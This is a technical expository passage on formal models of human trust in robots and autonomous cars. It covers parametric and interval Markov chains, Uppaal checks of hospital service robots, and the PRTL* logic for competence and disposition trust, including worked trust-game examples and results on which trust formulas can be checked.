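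The main difference between the two kinds of model is that a parametric chain can represent dependencies between probabilities, a point made in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Consider the probability that a driver who starts with low trust reaches high trust before misusing the car even once:

`P=? [ !"misuse" U "high" ]`

In each encounter at low trust, the driver reaches high trust without misuse with probability 0.9 × r × 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.441r, and misuses the car with probability 0.1r. The probability of reaching high trust before any misuse is therefore 0.441r/(0.441r + 0.1r), or 0.815, because r cancels out. In an interval model, the probabilities of reliance in routine and hard encounters can vary separately between 0.20 and 0.43, so the result can be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.90.

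Which model is more realistic depends on whether people rely equally in both kinds of encounter. In the delivery study, when their trust was low, people sent the robot out for 51% of simple deliveries and 46% of complex ones, although it was equally reliable at both. This difference is some reason to let the two numbers vary separately. But in the interval model's worst case, drivers rely more than twice as often in hard encounters as in routine ones, whereas people in the study relied on the robot slightly less for complex deliveries.

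Some algorithms for parametric models start with the looser calculation because it is easier. *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* describes one of these, parameter lifting, which drops the dependencies between parameters. If the designer requires the driver to reach high trust before any misuse with probability at least 0.7, the lower bound over the whole range of r is 0.67, so the check is inconclusive. Splitting the range at 0.3 and checking each part gives lower bounds of 0.746 and 0.755, which proves the requirement for the whole range.

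Intervals that include zero need special care because if r is zero, the driver never relies on the car and so never sees it succeed. The probability of ever reaching high trust is 1 for any positive r, but 0 if r is 0. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls models with such intervals unstable and shows that checking them against complex requirements takes more specialised automata. It also derives probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from sampled data. This matters in practice because the delivery study estimated that low trust never recovered after the robot denied a mistake, but data pooled from only 16 people cannot show that recovery never happens.

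Both kinds of model can give wrong results if they make a wrong assumption about which events change trust. The example assumes that a takeover leaves trust unchanged. In the delivery study, high trust became low with probability 0.86 after a person drove the robot manually. This figure may be partly an artefact, because the fitted model infers trust from the same decisions and people who keep driving manually will appear to have low trust. But if the figure is right and applies to the driver, high trust falls from 77% of encounters to 53%, and disuse rises from 21% to 35%. That level of disuse is well outside the table's range of 16% to 28%, so even a thorough check of r would not have revealed it.

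### Checking by simulation

A chain with eight states is easy to analyse exactly, but a model that also tracks distance, battery charge and a person's tiredness has continuous variables and too many combinations to enumerate. Statistical model checking handles such models by simulating many random runs and counting how often the property holds.

The number of runs needed depends on the probability being estimated. Estimating a probability near 0.5 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 400 runs. If every run succeeds, 29 are enough to put the probability above 0.90, because a system with a lower probability would succeed 29 times in a row less than 5% of the time. Rare events require many more runs. Showing that a collision happens in fewer than one encounter in a million would take about three million runs without a collision.

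Livia Lestingi and her colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano have applied this method to service robots in hospitals, using a tool called Uppaal. They started with a small model of a robot leading a patient down a corridor, presented in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020). The patient's fatigue rises towards 1 while they walk and falls while they rest, and they are exhausted after about 15 minutes of non-stop walking. The robot starts and stops at random, without regard to the patient. The probability that the patient collapses while the robot is moving is negligible for the first five minutes and passes 90% after two hours. The model's corridor is endless, so the two-hour figure doesn't describe a real hospital, but it shows that the robot needs to take fatigue into account.

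Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues describe a larger model in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*. The robot has a controller that stops when the patient is too tired, and the patient has what they call free will. When the controller tells the patient to start or stop, the patient obeys or disobeys with fixed probabilities, and may also start or stop spontaneously.

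The checks tested whether the robot could lead three different patients to a doctor's office. A young, healthy patient got there within 300 seconds with a probability between 0.72 and 0.82, and a healthy elderly patient with a probability between 0.80 and 0.90. Oddly, the elderly patient did better despite walking more slowly, but the two ranges overlap slightly, so the difference may be noise. A patient with severe respiratory disease had less than a 10% chance of arriving within 1,000 seconds, because the controller kept stopping to let the patient rest. The checks explored between about 213,000 and 2.9 million states and took 1 to 11.5 minutes on a 128-core machine.

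Free will is the closest thing in this model to a reliance rule, since a patient who obeys the robot is relying on it to know the way. But the probability of obeying is constant, so a patient whom the robot has just led to the wrong room is as likely to follow it again as before. This resembles the staged fire at Georgia Tech, though the modellers did not choose a constant probability for that reason. Because the probability never changes, the model cannot be used to check whether trust recovers.

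### Comparing the models with real runs

The Milan group then tested how well their models predicted actual missions. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021), in *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, translated the model into robot software and ran it in a simulator, where a person directed the human figures. The model's estimated probability of finishing a two-person mission within 70 seconds was between 0.90 and 1, and 96.1% of the simulator runs finished within that time.

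They also deliberately caused failures that the model did not cover. In one run, the second person started about 270 seconds late and the robot's battery ran out. In another, the second person left the planned route and walked until exhausted, after about 500 seconds. The model allows people to pause or disobey but not to take a different route, so its high probability of success did not account for wandering. Starting with more charge can fix the battery problem, but accounting for wandering requires changing the model.

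*Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications* (Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, 2023) reports a harder test, using a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, with simulated people. The 337 runs covered three scenarios and took about 64 hours. The largest gap between prediction and result was 6.7 percentage points, when the robot had to lead someone to a cupboard within 40 seconds. The model predicted a 43.3% success rate, and the robot succeeded in 50.0% of runs. In a scenario where the robot started with almost no charge, the model predicted certain failure and all 107 runs failed.

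These results support the model of the robot and its battery. They provide little evidence that the model describes people accurately, because Lestingi and colleagues generated the simulated people's behaviour from the same model they were testing. The researchers acknowledge this and leave experiments with real people to future work.

The method can still help a designer compare plans. In a scenario with two doctors and two patients, the model predicted that one elderly, sick patient would reach a fatigue level of 0.60. Taking that patient to the waiting room first, which allowed a longer rest before the walk to the doctor, cut the predicted level to 0.38. Even if the fatigue model is somewhat wrong, the new order is probably better, but a claim that the patient will stay below a specific limit needs more evidence.

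### Models of people without trust

Most applied work in this area models something other than trust. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) models people who do several tasks at once near a robot. It starts from a Q-table, which scores each action in each situation by the reward it is likely to bring. Earlier research found that such tables describe human behaviour reasonably well.

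Their procedure turns the table into an MDP of the person in a particular scenario. Where the table does not determine what the person will do, the MDP leaves the choice open instead of assigning a guessed probability. The researchers can then use PRISM to predict the person's behaviour. Adding the robot produces a two-player game, from which they compute the robot's best policy. They describe their prototype's results as promising. The method represents gaps in knowledge about people more accurately than a single guessed probability would. However, it has no variable for trust, so it cannot represent someone who becomes wary after seeing the robot fail.

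*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes work in progress on modelling driver attention. A neural network estimates how attentive a driver is from eye movements, heart rate and other signals. A controller, which the researchers construct using probabilistic model checking, then determines when to alert the driver or change the car's speed. But an attentive driver can still over-trust the car, as the crashes on Victor and colleagues' test track showed.

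Other researchers model human error. Lestingi and colleagues describe a method for assessing risk in factories where people and robots work together. Its developers later extended it to cover workers' mistakes, but it doesn't model what causes them. It can therefore show what happens if a worker reaches into the robot's path, but not whether the worker did so out of misplaced trust.

Trust is left out partly because it is hard to model at the right level of detail. In *Quantitative Verification for Human-CPS*, a poster on systems that combine people, software and machines, Feng argues that psychologists' models of cognition are too complex to verify, while the human models common in formal verification are too simple to describe operators well. The two-level example is on the simple side, since *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) cites experiments showing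 that trust has several levels and may be continuous. Using ten levels instead of two would increase the chain's states from eight to 40, which a model checker can easily handle. It would be harder to estimate a reliance rate and the chances of a rise or fall in trust for each level. The delivery study had 16 people from whom to estimate these for two levels.

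## A logic for stating how much one agent trusts another

The eight-state chain treats a driver's trust as a variable that is either low or high. It can't represent what the driver trusts the car to do, or distinguish doubt that the car can change lanes from doubt that it will. PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic) can express the two doubts separately. Huang and colleagues introduced it in 2017 and published a fuller version in 2019. They took the distinction between competence and disposition from Castelfranchi and Falcone, and calculate both from one agent's beliefs about another agent's mind.

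### Adding minds to a game

The framework starts from a stochastic multiplayer game, which extends an MDP to several agents. In each state every agent picks an action, and the combination of actions determines the probability of each possible next state.

The main example is a variant of the economists' trust game. Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the combined $15 into $40. He then either shares it, so that each gets $20, or keeps it all.

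If both players care only about their own money, Bob will keep the $40, so Alice should withhold. But in experiments, most people in Alice's position are willing to invest. The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers proposed changing the payoffs to reflect this: Bob gains an extra 5 for the trust he earns by sharing and loses 20 for the trust he destroys by keeping everything. Sharing is then worth 25 to Bob and keeping only 20, so it becomes an equilibrium for Alice to invest and Bob to share. It is still an equilibrium for Alice to withhold and Bob to plan to keep the money, because his plan doesn't affect his payoff if she withholds.

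Huang and colleagues keep the original payoffs and instead add every agent's goals and current intention to each state of the game. Goals are lasting attitudes, and an agent can have several, even conflicting ones. An intention is a commitment to one plan of action, and an agent has only one at a time. Alice's goal is to be either active or passive with her money. She invests with probability 0.9 if active and 0.3 if passive. Bob is either an investor, who wants long-term profits, or an opportunist, who wants quick ones. He can intend to share or to keep.

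Each step of the game is now either physical, when someone acts, or cognitive, when someone changes a goal or an intention. An agent's legal intentions are those the model's rules allow. Its possible intentions are those it would consider, given its goals and what has happened so far. Sharing and keeping are both legal for Bob. If he is an opportunist, keeping is his only possible intention. If he is an investor, he shares when he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active, and otherwise he keeps. The framework calls such conditions guards. With them, the modeller does not have to list what Bob would do after every possible history.

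### Estimating another agent's mind

Alice and Bob see each other's actions but not each other's goals or intentions, so each needs a starting estimate of these. A preference function gives the probabilities that one agent assigns to another's goals, or to the intentions the other might form in a given state. Despite its name, it doesn't describe what anyone wants. The probabilities may reflect experience, personal leanings or social norms, and a modeller with no information can make all the options equally likely.

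Bob initially thinks that Alice is active with probability 2/3. Alice thinks that Bob is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist. She also thinks that an investor would share with probability 3/4 and that an opportunist never would.

An agent's belief is a probability distribution over the histories that might have led to the present. Agent A's belief in a history h is

be_A(h) = Pr_A(h) / Σ Pr_A(h′),

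where Pr_A is the probability of a history according to A's preference functions, and the sum runs over all the histories that look the same to A as h does, including h itself.

Suppose Alice invests. To Bob, the probability that she is active and invests was 2/3 × 0.9, or 0.6, and that she is passive and invests was 1/3 × 0.3, or 0.1. His belief that she is active therefore rises from 2/3 to 0.6/0.7, or 6/7. If she had withheld, it would have fallen to 2/9. This changes what Bob does, because 2/3 is below his threshold of 0.7 and 6/7 is above it. If he is an investor, he now shares.

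The published calculations contain mistakes that could hide this. One gives Bob's initial belief that Alice is passive as 1/2, although it must be 1/3 if his belief that she is active is 2/3. *Verification of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Huang, 2017), a set of slides, uses the same game and gives the correct figure. Another calculation swaps Bob's two starting probabilities and doesn't update them after Alice invests. Bob would then assign probability 1/3 to her being active and keep the money. Updating the swapped probabilities would raise this only to 0.6, still too low for him to share.

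### The operators

PRTL* extends PCTL*, a standard probabilistic temporal logic. In a notation close to PRISM's, its grammar is:

```
φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ∀ψ | P⋈q [ψ]
    | G(A) φ | I(A) φ | C(A) φ
    | B⋈q(A) [ψ] | CT⋈q(A,B) [ψ] | DT⋈q(A,B) [ψ]
ψ ::= φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∨ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ
```

A formula φ is true or false after a given history, and a formula ψ is true or false of a particular future. The letter p stands for a basic fact, such as "Alice is richer than Bob". The symbol ∀ means "in every future", X means "at the next step", and ⋈ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >. "Eventually" and "always" can be defined from these.

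The second line of the grammar covers changes to an agent's goals and intentions. G(A) φ means that φ holds whichever goals A might adopt (this G is unrelated to the temporal G). I(A) φ means that φ holds whichever of its possible intentions A forms. C(A) φ means that A has at least one legal intention under which φ holds. For example, after Alice invests, `C(Bob) P<=0 [ X keep ]` is true whatever Bob's goal is, because he could always form the intention to share, whereas `I(Bob) P<=0 [ X keep ]` is true only if he is an investor.

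The third line contains the operators for belief, competence trust and disposition trust. Each compares q with an average over the histories that A can't tell apart, weighted by A's belief in each. When an agent's mental state fixes its behaviour, the averages are:

- belief: Σ be_A(h) × Pr(ψ after h)
- competence trust: Σ be_A(h) × max Pr(ψ after h if B intends x), over B's legal intentions x
- disposition trust: Σ be_A(h) × min Pr(ψ after h if B intends x), over B's possible intentions x

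If mental states don't fully determine actions, the full definition assumes that A acts as well as possible and everyone else acts as badly as possible.

| Formula | Plain reading | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| `B>=0.6(Bob) [ X invest ]` | Bob believes with probability at least 0.6 that Alice will invest next | True before she acts (0.7) |
| `CT>=0.9(Alice,Bob) [ X share ]` | Alice trusts Bob at least 90% to be able to share | True (1) |
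| `DT>=0.7(Alice,Bob) [ X share ]` | Alice trusts Bob at least 70% to be willing to share | False (0.5) |
| `B>=0.7(Bob) [ DT>=0.5(Alice,Bob) [ F share ] ]` | Bob believes with probability at least 0.7 that Alice trusts him at least 50% to be willing to share | True (1) |

The last formula has the value 1 because Alice's estimate of Bob is the same whether she is active or passive, so Bob can work out her trust without knowing which she is.

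Formulas with "at most" are easy to misread because they use the minimum for competence trust and the maximum for disposition trust. After Alice invests, `CT>=1(Alice,Bob) [ X share ]` and `CT<=0(Alice,Bob) [ X share ]` are both true. The second means that Bob can bring the chance of sharing down to zero, not that Alice doubts his ability to share. A modeller has to negate a formula with "at least" to say that Alice has little competence trust in Bob.

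All these formulas also assume that nobody changes goals or intentions during the future they describe. A driver's trust that a car will get home safely therefore makes sense only if one intention covers the whole trip.

### Why the three values differ

Once Alice has invested, she can't tell whether Bob is an investor or an opportunist, so she gives each a probability of 1/2. Her competence trust, her disposition trust and her belief that Bob will share are different averages over these two cases.

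| Chance that Bob shares | If he is an investor | If he is an opportunist | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under his best legal intention (competence trust) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Under his worst possible intention (disposition trust) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| By Alice's own estimate of his intentions (belief) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

Competence trust is 1 because even an opportunist could share if he chose to. Disposition trust is lower because an opportunist won't choose to. Belief is lower still because Alice thinks an investor might keep the money, although he would certainly share it after she invested.

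The paper reaches the same three values, but it swaps the entries for disposition trust, giving 0 to the investor and 1 to the opportunist. The average is still correct only because Alice considers the two equally likely. If she had assigned a probability of 0.8 to the investor, the swap would have given 0.2 instead of 0.8. The paper also assigns the belief of 3/8 to a moment before Alice invests, but that belief applies only after Bob has formed an intention that she can't see.

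Alice's decision could depend on which of the three values she uses. Investing pays her $20 if Bob shares and nothing if he doesn't, so its average payoff is $20 by her competence trust, $10 by her disposition trust and $7.50 by her belief. Withholding leaves her with $10. If she cares only about the average, competence trust favors investing, belief favors withholding, and disposition trust leaves her indifferent. In the 2017 version, she considers whether her disposition trust reaches a level such as 0.7 before she invests, and 1/2 would be too low. Belief seems the best guide to what she will do, because it alone depends entirely on her own estimates of Bob.

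Trust in this framework changes as the truster sees more. Suppose Alice and Bob play repeatedly and Bob's goal never changes. If he shares once, Alice becomes certain that he is an investor, since she thinks opportunists never share, and her disposition trust rises to 1. If he keeps the money instead, her probability that he is an investor and her disposition trust both fall to 1/5.

### Needing someone and being better off with them

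With two more operators, PRTL* can also express the dependence belief in Castelfranchi and Falcone's account. Strong dependence means that A needs B to achieve something. In the 2019 version, `ST>=q(A,B) [ψ]` is true if exactly one of `B>=q(A) [ψ]` and `CT>=q(A,B) [ψ]` is true. Huang and colleagues intend this to cover cases where ψ won't be likely enough unless B forms a suitable intention, and cases where ψ will be likely enough unless B forms an intention that spoils it.

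When q is 0.5, Alice strongly depends on Bob to share, because her belief is 3/8 and her competence trust is 1. When q is 0.3, she doesn't, because she already considers sharing likely enough.

The definition doesn't capture the second situation. As long as B's current intention is legal, B's best legal intention is at least as good, so competence trust can't be lower than belief. An operator for B's ability to make things worse would have to use B's worst legal intention.

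The 2017 version instead requires disposition trust to reach q and belief to stay below q. If q is 0.7, Alice does not depend on Bob under that definition, because her disposition trust is only 1/2. The later definition is better on this point, since people can need someone who is unwilling to help.

Weak dependence means that A is better off relying on B. The 2019 version compares the probability of success that A expects from B, given A's estimate of B's intentions, with the highest probability that A could achieve by changing its own intention. The 2017 version is less demanding and compares relying on B with doing nothing.

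### From Alice and Bob to a driver and a car

The game translates fairly directly to the driver behind the stopped truck. For the driver, leaving the car in control corresponds to investing and taking over to withholding. For the car, changing lanes corresponds to sharing and stopping behind the truck to keeping. Bob's hidden goal becomes a hidden setting that makes the car either assertive, so it changes lanes, or cautious, so it stops.

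Suppose the driver thinks the car is equally likely to have either setting, and that an assertive car changes lanes three quarters of the time, when in fact it always does. Suppose also that a lane change gets the car past the truck with probability 0.9. The driver's competence trust that the car will get past is then 0.9. Disposition trust is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and belief is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.34.

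In PRTL*, disposition trust includes the car's ability as well as its willingness, and it can never exceed competence trust. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, a driver can be nearly certain that a car will attempt a lane change but very doubtful that it will succeed. To express this in PRTL*, the modeller has to define the attempt as a separate task. The driver's disposition trust for that task is 0.5.

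A driver who could get past the truck with probability 0.9 by taking over would not weakly depend on this car, since 0.9 is more than 0.34. If the driver thought the car always changed lanes and succeeded 98% of the time, they would weakly depend on it. The earlier definitions of misuse and disuse make the same comparison, but they use actual success rates. Weak dependence uses the driver's expectations, so a driver can expect to do better by relying on a car that is in fact the worse choice.

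PRTL*'s operators can also express a robot's trust in a person, such as a car's disposition trust that its driver will take over when an alarm sounds. *Cognitive reasoning and trust in human-robot interactions* raises the question of how much robots should trust people. In the San Antonio crash, a car that relied on its own attention monitor would have trusted its driver too much.

### Over-trust as a gap

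PRTL* has no operator for over-trust, but its models contain both the robot's actual state and the person's beliefs about it, so a formula can compare the two. In the 2017 version, Huang and colleagues describe a simpler test. An agency gives Bob a rating q based on his investment record, and a checker then determines whether Alice's disposition trust that he is an investor exceeds q. The rating comes from outside the model and may be wrong.

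Replacing the rating with a probability calculated in the model gives a stricter test:

`DT>=0.85(driver,car) [ F past ] & I(car) P<=0.5 [ F past ]`

This is true if the driver trusts the car at least 85% to get past the truck and the actual chance is at most 50%, whichever possible intention the car forms. Calling this over-trust is an interpretation built on the framework, not part of the logic.

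For example, suppose a car always tries to change lanes, and succeeds 90% of the time with clean sensors and 50% of the time with dirty ones. The driver can't see the sensors and is 95% sure they are clean. The driver's disposition trust is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.88. If the sensors are in fact dirty, the gap between trust and reality is 0.38 and the formula is true. After the car fails once, Bayes' rule lowers the driver's trust to 0.82. The formula is now false, although the gap is still 0.32. Trust falls to 0.55 only after three failures in a row.

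A designer could replace `unfit` with this formula in the requirement `P<0.05 [ F (rely & unfit) ]`. The requirement would then limit the probability that a driver relies on the car while over-trusting it, rather than the probability of misuse in general.

In this framework, all agents know the true probabilities of physical events and share the same initial probabilities for the state of the world. They can disagree only about each other's goals and intentions. To give the driver a mistaken belief about the sensors, the modeller therefore has to treat "clean" and "dirty" as if they were goals of the car. This works, but it is an awkward way to represent an overestimate of what a machine can do, which is probably the mistake engineers most want to detect.

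Huang and colleagues prove that if an agent observes the whole state, its disposition trust reaches q exactly when the actual probability of success reaches q under every intention the other agent could have. Such an agent therefore can't over-trust anyone. This may not hold for people. If the drivers who crashed on Victor and colleagues' test track over-trusted the car, missing information was probably not the only reason.

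The trust game shows another difficulty with measuring the gap. Once Alice has invested, any particular Bob shares with probability 0 or 1, so her trust of 1/2 is too high for an opportunist and too low for an investor. It can match reality only across many Bobs. If 45% of them are investors, and therefore share, Alice over-trusts them when trust is measured by her disposition trust (0.5) but under-trusts them when it is measured by her belief (0.375). A modeller therefore has to decide which number represents trust before checking whether it is calibrated.

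### Intentions that the truster cannot see

Disposition trust is an odd measure of what Alice thinks because it depends on Bob's real possible intentions, which she can't observe. For example, if an overnight software update makes assertive cars stop behind trucks as well, the driver's disposition trust that the car will get past falls from 0.45 to 0 before the driver learns of the update, while the driver's belief stays at 0.34.

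The driver now expects too much of the car, but a test based on disposition trust would find no gap, because the update lowered both sides of the comparison. A test based on belief would find one:

`B>=0.3(driver) [ F past ] & I(car) P<=0 [ F past ]`

Disposition trust also depends on the worst possible intention, however unlikely. If an investor shared the money 99% of the time and kept it 1% of the time, Alice's disposition trust would fall from 1/2 to 0, because his worst possible intention would be to keep it. Huang and colleagues advise modellers to give agents only one or a few possible intentions in each situation, but two are enough to cause this problem.

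Under their definitions, disposition trust can differ from competence trust even when all legal intentions are possible, although they also remark that it can't. If sharing and keeping are both possible for every Bob, Alice's competence trust is 1 and her disposition trust is 0.

The paper discusses replacing Bob's real possible intentions with Alice's own estimates of them, including their probabilities, which would make her disposition trust 3/8. This seems better for checking over-trust, since a person's trust should change only when that person learns something. In the trust game, however, the change would make disposition trust equal to belief, so the operator would add nothing. It would also complicate nested formulas, because Bob would need to estimate Alice's estimate of his intentions when considering how far she trusts him. Huang and colleagues chose the simpler definition to avoid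 this complication early in the work.

### Perfect memory

Agents in the framework remember everything they have observed, know how many steps have passed, and apply Bayes' rule without error. In the dirty-sensor example, each success multiplies the driver's odds that the sensors are clean by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each failure divides those odds by 5, so one failure outweighs two successes but not three.

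This example offers another explanation for why failures change trust more than successes do. The Beta model gives them unequal weights, but here failures count for more only because they are rarer with clean sensors and so carry more information. In the Beta model, undoing a failure's effect on trust takes more successes if trust was high beforehand, whereas in this example three successes are always enough. An experiment that varied how many successes people saw before a failure could help decide between the two models.

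If the sensors never change, the order of events doesn't affect the driver's final belief, and a failure a year ago counts as much as one this morning. People, however, tend to remember recent experience better. Huang and colleagues suggest adding memory decay in future work. They note that discarding old memories would also allow an algorithm to solve the checking problem, which is unsolvable in general.

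### Whether trust is a probability

Huang and colleagues write that trust is generally accepted to describe a subjective probability, citing a 1990 book edited by the sociologist Diego Gambetta. But their introduction cites Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as willingness. These are different, because Alice could be 90% sure that Bob will share and still be unwilling to risk her $10.

PRTL* can express willingness through thresholds. For example, Alice might require a disposition trust of 0.7 before she invests. She would break even on average at 0.5, so the higher threshold represents caution. The 2017 version says that the right threshold depends on the context, but the logic gives no way to calculate it. For a driver, a researcher would have to estimate the threshold from the driver's decisions to rely on the car or take over.

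A probability can also leave out the reasons for it, as Castelfranchi and Falcone argue. Suppose Alice plays with a second Bob, who she knows will toss a fair coin to decide whether to share. Her disposition trust in him is 1/2, the same as in the first Bob, who may be an investor or an opportunist. PRTL* partly answers the objection because its model represents the two cases differently. If each Bob shares once, Alice's trust in the first rises to 1, while her trust in the second stays at 1/2.

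Other logics avoid probabilities. Huang and colleagues describe earlier formal versions of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, including work by Andreas Herzig, Emiliano Lorini and others, as non-quantitative. Their list also includes Audun Jøsang's *A logic for uncertain probabilities* (2001), which does not fit that description well because it deals with probabilities.

*Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) describes TCTL, a logic in which a formula can state that one agent trusts another to bring something about once a precondition holds. Its developers, Drawel and colleagues, translate such formulas into ordinary temporal logic so that existing model checkers can handle them. The modeller has to specify in advance which agents trust each other in which situations, and so can use TCTL to work out the consequences of trust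 but not to calculate trust from what someone has seen.

Akintunde and colleagues object to this assumption and propose a notion they call actual trust. An agent has actual trust in a group for a task if, in every state the agent can't rule out, the group has a strategy that guarantees the task at the next step and the task is consistent with the intentions of everyone in the group. The aim is to judge what others can do now instead of what they did in the past. For example, a delivery vehicle with an excellent record should lose trust if its battery is low.

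Actual trust has no degrees, so a car that gets past trucks 90% of the time would never qualify. It also relies on agents declaring their intentions publicly, so an opportunist who promised to share would be trusted. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that finding out an agent's true intentions is an open problem.

Actual trust is closer to verified trustworthiness than to the trust that leads people to rely on robots. The volunteers in the staged fire followed a robot without proof that it could lead them out. Akintunde and colleagues reasonably cite that experiment as a reason to verify robots in context, but their definition of actual trust can't describe what the volunteers thought. PRTL* at least allows a person to be wrong about a robot and to have varying degrees of confidence in it.

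Huang and colleagues illustrate PRTL* with invented numbers and report no experiments with people, so their work doesn't show whether the logic describes people accurately. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2019) separates the aim of describing how people trust each other from the aim of prescribing how robots should deal with human trust. PRTL* could be useful for prescription even if people don't reason like Alice and Bob, but predicting when a driver will over-trust a car requires an accurate description of how people trust.

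They suggest that trust sensors, such as the one built by Akash and colleagues, could supply preference functions and help validate the framework. That sensor produces a single estimate of whether a person trusts a machine, but a preference function needs a probability for each goal or intention the machine might have. Researchers would probably have to ask people directly what they think the machine is trying to do.

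An Oxford thesis, *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*, develops a related framework that also expresses trust through beliefs and gives agents mental as well as physical goals. It suggests that robots could reduce misuse if they could detect people's over-trust and inaccurate beliefs. Such a robot would have to estimate a driver's beliefs from their behaviour, whereas in the examples above the modeller chose them.

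## Which trust formulas a computer can check

Alice and Bob's game ends after two moves, so a few lines of arithmetic are enough to check any formula about it. But a driver and a car may meet thousands of incidents, and the driver's trust at each one depends on everything that happened before. Huang and colleagues describe a procedure for checking PRTL* formulas, but prove that no algorithm can carry it out for every model. They also identify three restricted versions of the problem that an algorithm can solve.

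### From guards to a checked formula

The first step of the procedure derives how agents change their goals and intentions. The modeller writes a guard for each goal and intention. For example, under one of Bob's guards, an investor shares if he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active. A guard can't refer to the future. Bob's guards can refer to Alice's trust only through his belief about it, because he can't observe it directly.

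A guard may return true (1), false (0) or a probability. The chance that an agent forms an intention is the value of that intention's guard divided by the sum of the guard values for all the agent's legal intentions. If Bob's guard for sharing returned his belief that Alice is active, 6/7, and his guard for keeping returned the remaining 1/7, he would share with probability 6/7. If every guard is false, the rule divides by zero, so the modeller must prevent this.

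The second step updates the preference functions, which are the agents' estimates of each other's minds. Alice initially believes that an investor would share with probability 3/4. If she also knows Bob's guards, she can work out that her investment has raised his belief that she is active to more than 0.7, so an investor would not keep the money. The update multiplies her estimates by the values of the guards and rescales them, which makes her certain that an investor would share. Her belief that Bob will share rises from 3/8 to 1/2.

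The third step checks the formula using the updated estimates, but the guards in the first step use the old ones. An agent may therefore act on a belief that differs from the one the checker reports for it. Repeating the steps might make the two beliefs match, but they are not guaranteed to converge.

### Why no algorithm can check every formula

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every input. Huang and colleagues prove that the first and third steps are both undecidable, even when only one agent's beliefs matter.

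The proof uses probabilistic automata, which have a finite number of states and read a word one letter at a time. Each letter has its own table of probabilities for moving between states. The emptiness problem is to decide whether some word leaves the automaton in an accepting state with probability at least ε. Mathematicians already knew that this problem is undecidable.

Huang and colleagues turn the automaton into a model of an agent watching a machine. At each step the machine picks a letter at random, shows it to the agent and changes its hidden state according to that letter's table. After the agent has seen a word, their belief that the machine is in an accepting state equals the probability that the word would leave the automaton in one. Now consider the formula

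`∃[ F B>=ε(agent) [ accepting ] ]`

where ∃ means "in some future". It is true exactly when a suitable word exists, so a program that could check it for every model would also solve the emptiness problem.

For example, the letters could be a car's dashboard readings, and the accepting states could be those in which the car is about to fail. No algorithm can then determine, for every possible car, whether the driver could ever become 90% sure that it is about to fail. The proof for the first step adds an intention that an agent can adopt only with this belief. So it is also undecidable whether a driver who takes over only when 90% sure would ever take over.

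This happens because agents remember everything, so an agent's belief can take infinitely many values even though the machine has finitely many states. In the dirty-sensor example, no two combinations of successes and failures give the same odds that the sensors are clean. A checker could try every history of one observation, then every history of two, and so on. This search will find a history that raises the belief to ε if one exists, but otherwise it will never end.

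Some models can still be easy to check. In the dirty-sensor model, each success raises the driver's belief that the sensors are clean, so enough successes raise it past any level short of certainty. Models are difficult when the hidden state keeps changing and the belief rises and falls without a simple pattern. Planning in POMDPs has the same difficulty.

### Three problems that an algorithm can solve

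**The bounded fragment** limits how far into the future a formula can look. It has no "always" and no unlimited "until" or "eventually", though Huang and colleagues note that versions with a step limit are allowed. It also limits how deeply beliefs and trust can be nested. The following requirement fits:

`P>=0.75 [ F<=10 DT>=0.7(driver,car) [ P>=0.9 [ X past ] ] ]`

It means that, with probability at least 0.75, the driver will within ten steps have at least 70% trust that the car is disposed to get past the truck with probability at least 0.9. The formula includes the inner `P>=0.9` because the fragment requires a probability or a quantifier directly before `X`. The simpler `DT>=0.7(driver,car) [ X past ]` has neither, but Huang and colleagues say they could relax this rule.

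The algorithm adds each agent's past observations to the state so it can evaluate beliefs without looking back. If each observation has four possible values, there are about a million histories of ten observations and a trillion of twenty. The running time is at most exponential (the class EXPTIME), but the exponential growth comes from the formula, and for a fixed formula the running time is polynomial in the number of states. The problem is also PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Huang and colleagues show this by encoding logical puzzles as games in which two agents take turns setting variables by forming intentions.

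The fragment can't express that a driver's trust will stay below some level for the whole life of the car. This matters little for most purposes, since requirements on trust usually need a time limit.

**The single-agent fragment** restores "until" and "always", and is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. It can express that a driver's trust stays low until someone services the car:

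`∀[ ¬DT>=0.5(driver,car) [ F past ] U serviced ]`

In return, its formulas can describe the beliefs and trust of only one agent, and these can't be nested or placed inside a probability operator. This rules out a formula saying that trust will recover with probability at least 0.9. Guards must also be trivial, so Bob's 0.7 threshold isn't allowed.

A further, more damaging restriction on the model is that, along any run, a trust formula must have the same truth value whenever the agent considers the same set of states possible. In the dirty-sensor example, the driver always considers both clean and dirty sensors possible, yet a second and third failure in a row lower trust from 0.82 to 0.55. A formula with a threshold of 0.7 therefore changes from true to false, so the fragment excludes the example. The fragment cannot handle a driver who gradually loses confidence across a threshold, although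 it can handle one who rules possibilities out.

**The almost-sure fragment** takes only polynomial time, which Huang and colleagues call very surprising. It covers formulas of one shape, such as

`∀[ G ( broken -> P>=0.95 [ F B>=1(driver) [ broken ] ] ) ]`

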